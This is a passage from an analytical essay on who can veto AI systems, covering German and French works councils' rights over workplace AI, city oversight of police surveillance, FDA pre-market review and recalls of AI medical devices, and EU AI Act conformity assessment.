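| Use of AI in working procedures (section 90) | Receive information and give its views |
| A major restructuring (sections 111 and 112) | Give its views and insist on compensation for staff, but not forbid the change |

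A works council can block software that counts a typist's keystrokes, but it cannot forbid the employer to replace the typist.

If an employer goes ahead without the works council's agreement, the council can ask a labour court to stop the launch or suspend a tool already in use, according to the law firm Covington's *Works Council Rights in AI Implementation Projects* (2026). A court may also find that employees did not have to follow instructions based on the system. A newly elected council can claim its rights even over a monitoring tool that the employer installed years before the council existed.

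### How a conciliation board breaks a deadlock

A conciliation board can override a works council's refusal. If a call centre wants software that times every call and the council refuses, either side can take the dispute to the board. Each side appoints the same number of members, and an independent chair joins them. If the two sides can't agree on a chair, the labour court picks one. The members vote first without the chair. If they tie, they discuss the matter again and vote with the chair, whose vote decides the outcome if the two sides are still split.

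The board has to weigh the interests of the business and its employees. It could allow the call-centre software but forbid managers from using an individual employee's times as grounds for dismissal. Its ruling replaces the agreement the two sides failed to reach. If one side boycotts the board, the remaining members decide without it. Either side has two weeks after the ruling to complain to the labour court that the board exceeded its powers.

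In Calabresi and Melamed's framework, the works council starts with a property rule, but if it and the employer can't agree, an outsider sets the terms, as under a liability rule. The veto stops the employer from acting alone and guarantees the staff a negotiation, but it doesn't guarantee that they can keep the software out.

Some works councils have a legal veto over certain systems. In Austria, monitoring systems that affect human dignity are unlawful without the works council's consent, according to Eurofound's *Austria* (2023). A company can also grant a veto by contract. *Human-centered AI through employee participation* (Haipeter, Wannöffel and colleagues, 2024) describes agreements signed by Deutsche Telekom, the German telecommunications group, that include a veto right over new AI systems.

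### ChatGPT in Hamburg

An employer can also stay outside number 6 by leaving employees to use a tool through their own accounts. In January 2024, the Hamburg Labour Court rejected a group works council's request for a temporary ban on ChatGPT and other AI tools at a medical technology manufacturer. The company had published guidelines and a manual that encouraged staff to try ChatGPT. Use was voluntary, and employees paid for their own private accounts, according to Fingerle and Schubert (2024).

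Orrick's *AI and German Co-Determination* (2024), a law firm's summary, gives three main reasons for the court's decision. The company had not installed ChatGPT on its own devices, it could not see into employees' private accounts, and it already had an agreement with the council about web browsers, whose history might otherwise have revealed who used the chatbot. The council also objected to the guidelines themselves, because rules on staff conduct need its agreement. The court replied that the guidelines concerned how employees did their work, not how they behaved. It also held that requiring staff to label text written with AI made no difference, because the information came from the employee and not from a device.

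This was a ruling in urgent proceedings, and small differences could change the result. If the company had bought the licences and could see the logs, number 6 would probably have applied. The decision gives employers an odd incentive to let staff use their own accounts, which avoids the veto but leaves the company with less control over what confidential material they paste into them.

### France: an opinion the employer can ignore

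French companies with at least 50 employees must consult their works council when they introduce new technology. The council receives information, has time to study it and gives an opinion. The employer may go ahead even if the opinion is negative, as the law firm Ogletree Deakins explains. But a judge can suspend a project if the employer starts before the council has finished, which gives the procedure some force.

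The court in Nanterre, near Paris, did this on 14 February 2025, in the first French ruling on AI in a company. The employer had presented several AI applications to its works council in January 2024, arguing that it was only testing them and did not have to consult anyone. It eventually opened a consultation, but the council said that it had too little time and information, and that the company was already using the tools.

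The judge ruled that the "pilot" counted as a first deployment because so many people were using the tools. The company had given one program, Finovox, to everyone who reported to the chief operating officer, and had trained the entire communications department to use another, Synthesia. The court found a "manifestly unlawful disturbance" of the council's rights, in the words of K&L Gates' *Deployment Of AI In The Workplace In France* (2025). The court suspended the project until the consultation ended and awarded the council €5,000.

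If the company disobeyed, it would owe €1,000 a day for each violation, for up to ninety days. The works council had asked for €50,000 a day. An employer that gained €5,000 a day from the tools would have made money by ignoring the order, at least until the judge imposed a higher penalty.

On 15 July 2025, the court in Créteil went a step further. A publisher of trade journals had introduced AI tools that polished articles, transcribed recordings, summarised texts and drafted articles from the transcripts. It repeatedly refused to negotiate with its works council about them. The judge held that AI was plainly a new technology and that tools like these were likely to affect the working conditions of people in the press, so the company should have consulted first. He suspended the tools but not the working groups in which staff were discussing AI, as CMS's *L’IA suspendue* reports. If a project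 involves a series of decisions, the employer has to consult on each of them. <br>

On 2 September 2025, a Paris judge ruled that France Télévisions, the public broadcaster, had to consult its works council on a plan to give all employees a generative AI platform that about 800 of them already had. The judge required this even though he or she admitted that nobody yet knew the platform's exact effects on staff. The broadcaster had also updated a chatbot that answered staff questions about personnel matters. That update needed no new consultation, because it used the same technology as the version on which the council had already given its opinion.

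In CMS's *Intelligence artificielle*, Grégoire Loiseau, a law professor who works with CMS, criticises the second half of that ruling. He thinks a council should have to point to a foreseeable risk, not just a suspicion, especially when hundreds of people have used the tool for months. He also argues that a suspension makes sense only if the company can still change its plans in response to the opinion. That is usually easier with software than with an office move, since the company can switch software off, but a suspension still costs money.

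In another Paris case, decided on 10 February 2026, the employer won outright. The court cancelled the works council's decision to appoint an expert to study the company's plan to offer staff Copilot 365. It gave two reasons, either of which would have been enough. The company was running a four-month trial with volunteers and had not yet decided on a full launch, and the assistant was not meant for any specific task or job, so its effect on working conditions was very limited. The judge added that higher productivity is not a health risk in itself. However, the council can still demand a consultation if a trial goes on so long that the launch is effectively decided, according to CMS's *Copilot 365 n’est pas un projet important*.

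French employers can therefore avoid consultation for a while by keeping a trial short, voluntary and general. That is reasonable if the trial is a real test. But the employer controls the trial in the French cases, not a regulator as in Guerreiro and colleagues' two-stage policy. In a talk to works councils, *Künstliche Intelligenz, die Herausforderungen sind jetzt!* (2026), Dietmar Kuttner proposed a compromise for Germany in which the law would require every AI tool to go through a demonstration, a proof of concept and a pilot before its general launch.

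### What happened when German plants bought robots

The best evidence on whether works councils hold back technology concerns industrial robots. *Organized Labor Versus Robots?* (Findeisen, Dauth and Schlenker, 2025) studies German plants that installed their first robots between 2015 and 2018. It matches production workers in these plants with similar workers in plants that had no robots. The two plants were in the same broad industry, and either both had a works council or neither did. The study follows 17,721 workers in 718 plants from four years before the robots arrived to three years after.

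In plants with a works council, workers were about 4 percentage points more likely than their matched counterparts to stay with their employer after the plant adopted robots. This effect is sizeable, since only about 12% of production workers had left their original plant after three years. Workers in plants without a council saw no such gain. Workers aged 55 and over benefited most, because people who lose a job at that age often struggle to find another. Councils raised their chance of having any job by 2 percentage points.

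Average wages did not change, but workers in routine manual jobs earned about 3.5% more with a council than without one, because plants without councils cut pay for these jobs. Councils protected against job loss only where replacement workers were easy to find, since employers elsewhere already had their own reasons to keep people.

Findeisen and colleagues found no sign that plants with works councils were less likely to adopt robots. They also compared the plants that did:

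| Difference between plants with and without a works council | Before the robots | Around their arrival | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of staff in training, percentage points | +5 | +15 | +7 |
| Value added per worker | +12% | +16% | +30% |

Only the training gap around the robots' arrival and the productivity gap afterwards were statistically significant. Plants with councils also had a larger share of the big, fenced-off robots that tend to be more productive. One possible explanation is that a council makes it expensive to dismiss people, so a robot that would save only a little money is no longer worth buying. If so, the council is preventing some false approvals without causing many false refusals.

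The researchers acknowledge that these plant comparisons do not prove cause and effect. Councils exist only where staff take the initiative to elect one, and those plants tend to be larger and more productive anyway. The estimates for individual workers are stronger, but they too assume that, without councils, robots would have had similar effects in both kinds of plant.

The robot study is even weaker evidence about AI. A robot is a large purchase that arrives on a known date, which gives the council an obvious time to bargain, whereas AI often arrives in a software update or through an employee's private account. The study covers production workers, but German companies use AI most in IT, administration and sales. Councils also probably protected jobs through their powers over dismissals and pay grades, not through their right to block monitoring devices. The study measured jobs, pay and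 productivity, so it provides no evidence about secret monitoring or wrong decisions by software. It is evidence against the claim that strong staff rights generally keep new technology out.

The Oxford Internet Institute's *Worker Voice and AI Adoption* project should provide a more direct test. Its researchers are combining company records with new employer surveys to find out whether German works councils affect which AI tools companies adopt and how they use them. The project runs from November 2025 to September 2028.

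### How often works councils use their power over AI

The most useful figures so far come from a telephone survey by the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin, reported in *The Growing Use of AI in the Workplace* (Krzywdzinski and Wotschack, 2026). In 2025 the institute interviewed managers at 440 companies with at least 50 employees and works council members at 233 of them. All the companies had a works council, so the survey offers no comparison with companies without one.

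Even in these companies, only 53% of the councils took part in introducing new technology, and 35% in planning it. Planning matters more, because that is when companies make the main design decisions. Krzywdzinski and Wotschack report that management regularly involves the council in about half the companies, while in the others the council has to fight for rights it already has by law. Typical disputes concern how long a pilot may last, whether the council can bring in an expert, and what happens to performance data.

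Councils are catching up, though. The number of companies with a specific agreement on AI rose from 4 in 2024 to 31 in 2025. The mix of companies differed between the two years, but the number also rose among the 160 that took part in both, from 2 to 12.

The survey did not count how often councils refused a tool or made the employer change it. Such a count would be hard to interpret because an effective veto may lead to few refusals. An employer that expects a refusal may drop its plan or turn off the monitoring features before it asks.

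### City councils and police surveillance

Outside work, few people are represented by a body that can refuse a system on their behalf. Some American cities provide one for police technology. In 2019, San Francisco banned its police and other city departments from using face recognition. The same ordinance required them to get approval from the Board of Supervisors, the city's elected council, for other surveillance technology. This gives residents an indirect veto through the supervisors they elect.

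Such councils sometimes set conditions instead of refusing. In September 2022, the San Francisco board voted 7 to 4 to let the police watch live footage from private security cameras, but only for a fifteen-month trial. San Diego has both a veto and a consultation right. In 2023, its Privacy Advisory Board, which can only give advice, opposed a network of streetlight cameras and number-plate readers, but the city council approved it. These single decisions do not show how often councils refuse.

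San Francisco's veto over police technology lasted about five years in its original form. In March 2024, voters passed Proposition E, which lets the police start using a new surveillance technology and submit a policy for it within a year. They can then keep using the technology unless the Board of Supervisors votes against it.

### The cost of delay

German employers want a similar change. In September 2026, their confederation, the BDA, demanded that employers be allowed to act provisionally in urgent cases without waiting for the works council or a conciliation board, according to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Arbeitgeber* (2026). For restructurings, it wants a deadline after which the employer decides, which would replace the council's rights before the decision with a check afterwards.

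Employers are right that the threat of delay gives councils bargaining power. Suppose a tool would save a company €20,000 a month and conciliation would take six months. The company would give up as much as €120,000 to avoid the wait, even if it was certain to win. It also has to pay for the conciliation board. A council can use this pressure to get concessions unrelated to the tool. Findeisen and colleagues note that councils' legal powers are strong enough to make employers cooperate in areas those powers don't cover. The law firm Luther complains that some councils obstruct on principle and exercise their rights for the sake of it.

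The union IG Metall replies that works councils protect employees' health and rights and need strengthening (Rhein-Zeitung, *IG Metall*, 2026). The law also limits hold-up. One council represents all the employees, so the employer does not face a thousand separate owners as the town did at Guidacres. The employer can call in the conciliation board itself, and the council may not organise a strike. Council members also work for the company, so they lose if it falls behind its competitors. The robot study fits this more optimistic view, but it did not measure how long negotiations took, and a six-month delay matters more for software that is out of date within a year than for robots.

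Germany's governing coalition has taken up the complaint but not settled it. In its July 2026 programme, *Ein Programm für Aufschwung und Beschäftigung*, it promises to make introducing software and updates simpler and faster "in line with" co-determination, and asks unions and employers to propose how. It would also treat most applications to federal authorities as approved if the authority has not responded after four months, but it does not propose this rule for works councils. By December 2026, unions and employers had agreed on a joint position on the opportunities of AI but not on co-determination, according to *DGB und BDA einigen sich bei KI-Papier nicht auf Mitbestimmung* (2026).

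A deadline for the conciliation board seems better than letting the employer deploy the tool first. It would shorten the delay while still letting staff negotiate before the tool is in place, but the board would need enough technical help to decide in time.

### Expertise and independence

Because works council members are seldom software specialists, German law treats an outside expert as necessary whenever a council has to assess AI, and the employer pays. But only 17% of the councils in the Weizenbaum survey had used this right, and 51% had taken no steps to learn about AI, down from 70% a year earlier. Only 37% thought management had told them enough to understand the AI in use.

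The council still has to agree the details with the employer, which can lead to further disputes. In 28% of the companies, the two sides disagreed about what counted as AI. Research reviewed by Haipeter and colleagues found that most councils react to digital projects by trying to limit the damage, and that those in smaller companies often feel overwhelmed. Such a council can bargain over who sees performance data, but it is unlikely to discover that a ranking model treats older employees unfairly unless somebody gives it test results.

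Council members also depend on the company whose plans they assess. The Act forbids the employer to punish or reward them for their work on the council, but it cannot remove the temptation to stay on good terms with management. Members must keep business secrets that the employer has marked as confidential, so a council that learns of a fault in a hiring tool may be unable to warn other companies that use it.

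A council can also favor its own voters in ways that harm other people. Existing workers elect works councils, so one would expect the councils to put those workers ahead of new hires. In the robot study, plants with works councils kept more of their existing workers but hired significantly fewer new ones around the time the robots arrived. Total employment did not differ between plants with and without councils.

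### People without a representative

Most German companies have no works council. Ostfriesen-Zeitung cites a study by the employer-friendly German Economic Institute, which found works councils in only 7% of establishments. These are mostly large, so they employ about a third of private-sector staff, down from half in 1996. Staff in most small companies therefore have no legal veto over monitoring software, and they are also the least likely to have a lawyer or union official to turn to.

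Job applicants are worse off than staff. About 11% of the companies in the Weizenbaum survey used AI for a first screening of applications. A works council can reject hiring guidelines, and in establishments with more than 500 employees it can demand that the employer draw some up. This gives applicants some indirect protection, especially if the council cares about discrimination. But their interests may conflict with those of the staff, who elect the council. For example, the Act lets the council demand that the employer advertise vacancies internally before filling them.

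A legislature could give applicants a representative, such as an anti-discrimination body with the right to call in a conciliation board. The legislature would have to decide who appoints that body and whose interests come first when a tool helps some applicants and hurts others. San Francisco avoids this problem by using an elected council, but a majority may be willing to approve cameras used mostly to watch a minority.

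When a hospital buys software that reads scans, its works council can negotiate over whether the software records how fast each radiologist works. The council cannot veto the software for missing tumours, and patients have no equivalent body, so they have to rely on the regulators who approve medical devices.

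## Medical device approval: what review before sale catches and misses

In the United States, a company generally needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it can sell software that analyzes medical scans. The FDA can therefore veto these products, and it has been deciding on AI devices since 1995. Few other kinds of AI have such a long record of review before sale, and researchers can compare the evidence makers had at the start with what went wrong later.

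### Three routes to market

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk and offers three main routes to market. *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026) reports that the agency had authorised 1,614 AI devices by September 2026. About three-quarters are for radiology, and 96% took the easiest route.

| Route | Which devices it is for | What the maker has to show | AI devices so far |
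|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | Devices similar to one already legally on sale | The device is as safe and effective as the existing one | 1,553 |
| De Novo | New kinds of device with low or moderate risk | The device is safe and effective in its own right | 40 |
| Premarket approval | High-risk devices | Clinical evidence, often from trials, of safety and effectiveness | 21 |

Suppose a company has written a program that marks possible tumours on chest scans. To use the FDA's 510(k) route, it names a similar product already on the market, called the predicate, and compares the purpose and technology of the two, usually adding test results. If the FDA decides that the new program is "substantially equivalent" to the predicate, the company can start selling it. The company does not have to show that patients do better when their doctors use the program.

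A 510(k) device can reach hospitals without a prospective study, which enrols patients first and then observes what happens to them. The predicate, the already marketed device it is compared with, is supposed to have established that this kind of device is acceptable, so the maker only has to show that its own version is no worse. Makers of scan-reading software can also test the program on old scans with known diagnoses instead of enrolling new patients. This kind of retrospective test can measure how many tumours the program finds, but not whether busy radiologists look less carefully once they have it.

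The value of the comparison depends on the predicate. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) points out that the predicate may itself have had no rigorous clinical testing, so small added risks can build up over generations of devices. About a third of AI devices cleared through 510(k) descend from devices with no AI in them. FDA rules let a device serve as a predicate after its maker has voluntarily recalled it, according to *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025).

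Small tests make a gradual decline hard to see. Among the device summaries that gave a sample size, Lin and colleagues found a median of 300. If half of those 300 people had a tumour and the program found 90% of them, the margin of error would be about five percentage points. A successor that found only 87% could easily look equivalent.

Review time depends heavily on the kind of submission. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps device makers with applications, reports median times of 29 days for one kind and 170.5 days for another in *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos*, and warns that a De Novo decision can take more than a year.

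### The evidence at clearance

Windecker and colleagues read the public FDA documents for all 903 AI devices listed by the end of August 2024. For 505 of them (56%), the documents reported a study of how the device performed in a clinical setting. For 218 (24%), they stated that no such study had been done, and for the remaining 180 they did not state whether one had been done. Only 53 of the 505 studies were clearly prospective, including 12 randomised trials. More than half of the 505 entries did not give the study's design, and fewer than a third reported results separately for men and women.

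Lin and colleagues compared reporting on devices cleared before 2021 with reporting on later ones. The share whose makers had checked for demographic bias rose from 2.5% to 19.3%, but the share with published safety assessment results fell from 36.8% to 13.4%.

Evidence about patients' health is rarer still. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, could link only 34 devices to registered trials. Three of those trials had a main outcome that matters directly to patients, such as death or serious illness. The true numbers are probably higher, because the search relied on links to trial registrations in the FDA's summaries. Windecker's team had already found 53 prospective studies in a smaller set of devices. The FDA may also see evidence that it does not publish, but hospitals can't use that evidence to choose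 between products.

### What the FDA's reviewers catch

When reviewers make a company fix a fault before sale, the public seldom hears about it. A dispute over whether some of these reviews were necessary has made a little of this public. In October 2025, Harrison.ai, which makes radiology software, asked the FDA to exempt several types of tool that detect, diagnose or triage disease on scans. A company with clearance for one such tool could then have sold new ones without another 510(k) if it monitored them after sale. The FDA refused on 1 April 2026 and would not accept makers' monitoring plans in place of review, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*.

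Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that, according to the FDA's reply, the agency had first put on hold every 510(k) it cleared over several years under one product code for computer-aided detection or diagnosis. In each case, the reasons included faults in the performance tests or their results. Many of these companies already had clearance for a similar product, so earlier experience had not prevented the faults.

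Harrison.ai draws the opposite conclusion in *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*. It argues that if every application runs into trouble, the FDA should re-examine the evidence it demands. The figure is consistent with both conclusions. Choosing between them requires knowing how many of those holds led a company to repair its software or drop a claim it could not support, and how many only led to more paperwork. Data on features that companies remove in response to reviewers' objections would be useful to both sides, but Harrison.ai says the FDA does not systematically track these removals, although it does track refusals and withdrawn applications.

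The petition also claimed that radiologists would readily notice if a change made a tool unsafe. The FDA disagreed. When software flags a suspicious spot on a mammogram, a doctor often can't tell whether it is a false alarm without a biopsy. A missed tumour is even harder to notice, because nobody orders a biopsy when a scan looks clear. This is a good argument for testing before sale, since a test on scans with known diagnoses can count the errors that users can't see. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) added that the exemption would have let in entirely new products, including ones with novel designs and data sources, as well as small modifications of old ones.

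### Sixty devices with recalls

Recalls are a rough measure of what review misses. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024. It found 182 recall events involving 60 devices (6.3%). Of these events, 109 involved errors in diagnosis or measurement, and another 44 involved delays or loss of function. At the end of the study, 108 of the recall events were still unresolved.

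Of the 182 recall events, 79 (43.4%) happened within a year of clearance, about double the rate that earlier research reported for 510(k) devices in general. Lee's team thinks 510(k) review may overlook early failures of AI. The 43.4% figure slightly overstates this problem because many AI devices were new, and a device that has been on sale for a year can only have had an early recall. By Mesko's count, the FDA authorised 388 AI devices in 2022 and 2023 alone.

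Lee's team also estimated how long devices last without a recall, accounting for their different ages. About 3.4% of devices had a recall in their first year, 6.5% within three years and 8.2% within five. The yearly rate of first recalls fell by about half after the first year, so differences in device age don't explain the early concentration of recalls.

The researchers then compared the odds that makers recalled a device, meaning the number of devices recalled divided by the number not recalled. They adjusted for year of clearance and medical specialty.

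- For devices with no reported clinical validation, the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high as for the others, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 4.7.
- For devices from companies listed on a stock exchange, the odds were 5.9 times as high as for those from private companies, with an interval of 2.4 to 14.6.

Listed companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recall events and almost 99% of the recalled units. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too early, but the study can't rule out company size as the explanation. Large companies tend to sell to more hospitals, and more users make more complaints. A company with a large compliance department may also be quicker to call a correction a recall.

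### A second study with a weaker result

*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that makers had recalled 43 of the 903 devices that Windecker's team had collected. Half of these recalls came within 458 days of authorisation.

Ren's team found 43 recalled devices and Lee's found 60, partly because Ren's team started with 47 fewer devices and stopped counting at the end of August 2024, almost three months before Lee's. That is a short time for another 17 devices to have their first recall, so the two teams probably also matched recalls to devices differently. The figure of 182 is Lee's count of recall events. Lee's team counted each pairing of a device with a recall number as one event, so a recall that covered four devices added four events, and a device with five recalls added five.

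In a simple comparison, Ren's results look much like Lee's. Devices without a clinical study were three times as likely to be recalled as devices with one.

| What the FDA documents showed | Devices | Devices recalled | Modelled chance of recall within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clinical study | 505 | 13 (2.6%) | 3.7% |
| No clinical study | 218 | 17 (7.8%) | 4.9% |
| No information either way | 180 | 13 (7.2%) | 5.4% |

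The last column comes from a statistical model that accounts for more than thirty other characteristics. It gives the risk of recall for one typical product, a North American radiology device that combines hardware with software and has no reported safety problems. For this product, the lack of a study raises that risk by about a third instead of tripling it.

The main result for clinical evidence is a hazard ratio, which compares the recall rates of two groups of devices over time. For devices with no information about a study, it was 1.39, with a 95% credible interval of 0.84 to 3.52. Given the model and the data, there is a 95% probability that the true ratio lies in that range. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference, so the data are compatible with no effect, a slight reduction in risk or a large increase. Ren and colleagues still list this as a finding because they required only an 80%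 probability that the ratio was above 1.

Hardware could explain much of the gap between the simple comparison and the model. Makers recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with equipment, such as scanners, but only 2.1% of programs sold on their own. In the model, the combined devices had a hazard ratio of 4.45, and its interval (1.92 to 10.66) excludes 1.

A made-up example shows how this could mislead. Suppose 100 scanners have a recall rate of 12%, 100 programs have a rate of 2%, and clinical studies affect neither rate. If 80 of the scanners and 20 of the programs have no study, the recall rate is 10% for devices without a study and 4% for those with one. Anyone who ignored the hardware would conclude that studies prevent more than half of recalls. Lee's team adjusted for specialty, year and type of company, but not for hardware.

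The model may also underestimate the value of a clinical study. Ren's team used a method that shrinks weak associations towards zero, which guards against false findings but can hide small effects. They also adjusted for problems that users and makers reported after launch. If poor testing leads to such problems, which then lead to a recall, this adjustment removes part of the effect they were looking for. So the threefold difference is a poor guide to how many recalls a clinical study would prevent. The effect is probably smaller, and these data can't rule out that it is zero.

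Ren's team also examined which kinds of problem preceded recalls. The most prominent was usage, a category that includes people using a device in ways its maker did not expect. Of the 31 devices with a reported usage problem, makers had recalled 12, or 39%, compared with 3.6% of the rest. The hazard ratio was 3.33, again with an interval that just includes 1 (0.97 to 10.71). Some of this link is circular, because the researchers took many reports from safety notices in which makers announce corrective action. But it makes sense that review would miss such problems, because a retrospective test on stored scans does not involve users.

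### Design faults and later changes

A third study, *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025), examined the causes of 162 recalls of AI devices cleared through the 510(k) route by March 2024.

| Cause recorded for the recall | Recalls | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Software design | 68 | 42% |
| Device design | 13 | 8% |
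| Design or control of production processes | 22 | 14% |
| Later changes to software, processes, suppliers or labels | 11 | 7% |
| Still under investigation | 37 | 23% |
| Other causes | 11 | 7% |

Half of the recalls therefore stem from the design of the software or the device, compared with 22% for 510(k) devices of all kinds. These design faults were probably present at clearance, so a reviewer could in principle have asked for a test that would have found them. Changes to the software itself account for only 7 of the 162 recalls. On these figures, better review before sale could catch more faults than stricter control of updates.

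That conclusion calls for caution because the makers decide which cause to report, although the FDA checks their reasoning. If an update introduces a coding error, the maker might record it as a design fault. If all the cases still under investigation turned out to involve later changes, the share of changes would rise from 7% to 30%. Companies also fix many faults with ordinary software updates that nobody labels as recalls. Makers may also prefer correcting their software to blaming their customers, which could explain why "use error" appears only twice among the 162 despite Ren's finding about usage.

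"Design fault" is also a broad term. Lin and colleagues list examples from 113 recalls of 40 devices. One program could display images flipped left to right, another could bring up a different patient when a doctor compared scans, and a third underestimated a radiation dose. Careful bench testing, without any patients, might have caught all three. Low sensitivity in a diagnostic program is harder to catch, because the program may do well on the maker's own scans and badly in a hospital with older machines or sicker patients. Detecting the problem takes a clinical study in several places, or experience in use.

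Other recalls had little to do with AI. Lubricating grease left spots on images from head scans, a probe handle was prone to cracking, and one scanner was loud enough to threaten patients' hearing. A study of how well the algorithm finds disease would probably not have revealed the problem with the handle. This is another reason to doubt that clinical evidence alone explains the difference in recall rates.

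### What recalls cannot prove

A recall happens only after somebody notices a fault, reports it and acts on it. A device that nobody examines closely will have a clean record, however many tumours it misses, while a careful company may recall a product over a fault that has hurt no one. Lin and colleagues found 489 reported adverse events for 36 of 691 devices: 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death. So few reports may mean that the devices are fairly safe, or that doctors rarely connect a late diagnosis with the software that read an earlier scan, and recall data can't distinguish the two.

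Companies that pay for clinical studies also differ from those that don't. They may employ better engineers, choose easier medical problems or train their customers more thoroughly. Any of these could lower the recall rate, and studies of recalls can adjust only for characteristics in public records. Nobody randomly assigned devices to stricter or lighter review, which would have separated the effect of review from these differences.

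The data also don't allow a useful comparison between the three routes. In Windecker's dataset, 4.8% of 510(k) devices had a recall and none of the 22 devices that took the stricter De Novo route did, but 22 devices are too few to show a difference. At the 510(k) rate, they would produce about one recall, with roughly a one-in-three chance of none. Only two devices had gone through premarket approval, and one of them had a recall. The studies compare devices with more and less evidence after nearly all of them passed the same kind of review. They can't show what would have happened without that review, because products that the FDA stopped, or that makers never submitted, don't appear in a list of recalls.

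### The case against stricter review

Lee and colleagues would require prospective evaluation, or let clearances lapse if makers don't produce confirming data. Both would cost money, and the first would make patients wait. *Closing the AI Innovation Gap* describes a radiologist in Sydney whose software checks a chest X-ray for hundreds of findings, and a colleague in Chicago who has to work without it. The company says that AI assists with only about 1% of diagnostic radiology tasks in the United States and that the country could be short up to 42,000 radiologists by 2033. In rural areas, a scan taken at night may wait a long time to be read, so patients without access to imperfect software sometimes get no prompt reading.

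Harrison.ai sells this kind of software, which is a reason to check its figures but not to dismiss its argument. Part of its complaint is about expensive studies in which several radiologists read the same cases with and without the AI. The company would like the FDA to rely mainly on tests of the software alone, arguing that doctors verify its output anyway. That would remove the evidence of how people respond to the tool. If usage problems are as common among recalled devices as Ren's team found, cutting these studies seems a poor way to save money.

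Economists have estimated the harm from delays in approving drugs. From 1992, drug companies paid the FDA fees that let it hire more reviewers and decide faster. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues estimated in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (2008) that the earlier access was worth 140,000 to 310,000 life-years. They put the extreme upper limit of the harm at 56,000 life-years lost, based on drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons. These numbers are rough because they were converted from economic gains instead of observed in patients, but the gap is large. It supports hiring more reviewers rather than requiring fewer trials, because the fees shortened the FDA's deliberations and companies still had to run their trials.

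Stern (2017) found in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* that the first company to bring a new type of high-risk device to the FDA waited about 7.2 months (34%) longer for approval than later entrants. She estimated the cost of such a delay at 7% or more of the total cost of bringing the device to market. A company can avoid that cost by letting a competitor go first, so slow review of new devices may discourage the inventions that patients most need.

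Nobody seems to have made a comparable estimate for AI devices, but simple arithmetic can illustrate the tradeoff. Suppose a stricter rule delays every new tool by six months and keeps all the harmful ones off the market. Suppose also that 5 out of 100 tools are harmful, about the share with recalls, and that without the rule each would stay in use for 15 months, about Ren's median time to recall. Under the rule, patients lose 95 × 6 = 570 months of useful tools and avoid 5 × 15 = 75 months of harmful ones. The rule is worthwhile only if a harmful tool does at least 7.6 times as much damage each month as a useful tool does good.

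Suppose that recalls reveal only a fraction of the problem, so that 20 of the 100 tools are harmful and stay in use for five years. The same rule gives up 480 months of useful tools and prevents 1,200 months of harmful ones. It would be worthwhile even if a harmful tool did only half as much damage as a useful tool does good. The choice depends mostly on how many harmful devices nobody has noticed, which recall studies can't measure.

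The FDA may soon have to make this choice with even less experience. As of September 2026, it had not authorised any device that uses generative AI, according to Mesko. A program that drafts a full report on any scan has no obvious predicate, and its errors are much harder to list in advance than those of a program that looks for one disease. In August, the FDA (2026) asked the public how it should evaluate such devices before sale and monitor them afterwards.

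## Review of AI systems before release in the EU and the United States

The FDA can keep scan-reading software off the market, but most AI is not medical. The EU AI Act requires checks before sale on systems for fields such as hiring and policing, though it leaves most of the checking to the companies that make the systems. In June 2026, President Trump ordered a US government review of the most capable general-purpose models. Companies can decline to take part, and the order gives officials no power to block a model's release.

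### How a high-risk system reaches the EU market

An AI system can be high-risk under the Act because of its use in one of the eight areas listed in Annex III, which include biometrics, education, employment and law enforcement. A system can also be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product, such as a lift or a medical device, that needs an outside assessment under EU product law. The provider (usually the maker) of either kind of system has to manage its risks, use suitable training data, document the design and make human oversight possible.

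A company that sells software for ranking job applicants, for example, follows the internal control procedure in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex VI*. Its own staff check its quality management, compare the technical documentation with the EU AI Act's requirements, and confirm that the company developed the software as the documentation describes. The company then signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark and registers the software in an EU database. A regulator may ask for the documentation later.

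The provider of an Annex III system can avoid the pre-release assessment required for high-risk systems if it concludes that its system poses no significant risk, for example because the software only turns scanned application forms into text. It still has to write down its reasons and register the system.

Outside assessment is compulsory mainly for some biometric systems, such as face recognition software, and never for hiring tools. A provider of one of these biometric systems can choose between assessing itself and going to a notified body if it has fully applied the EU's harmonised technical standards. If the standards don't exist, or the provider has followed only part of them, it must use the notified body, according to Article 43 on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk.

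A notified body can veto a system by refusing it a certificate. It can also demand more tests and examine the training data. If the training data are at fault, the provider must retrain the system before applying again. A public regulator takes the notified body's place for biometric systems meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities.

| System | Who assesses it | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
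| Hiring, education, credit and other non-biometric uses in Annex III | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometrics, with harmonised standards fully applied | The provider or an outside body, as the provider chooses | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometrics, with standards missing or only partly applied | An outside body | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety components of products such as lifts | Whoever the product's own law specifies | 2 August 2028 |

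The dates come from the amending regulation that the European Union adopted in July 2026, which also narrowed the rules for products. Software that only makes a product more convenient or efficient no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger people. Machinery moves to its own law. Adding high-risk AI to a product does not by itself oblige the manufacturer to have an outside body assess it. If the product's law lets manufacturers who follow harmonised standards assess their own products, they can still do so, provided they also follow standards that cover all the AI requirements.

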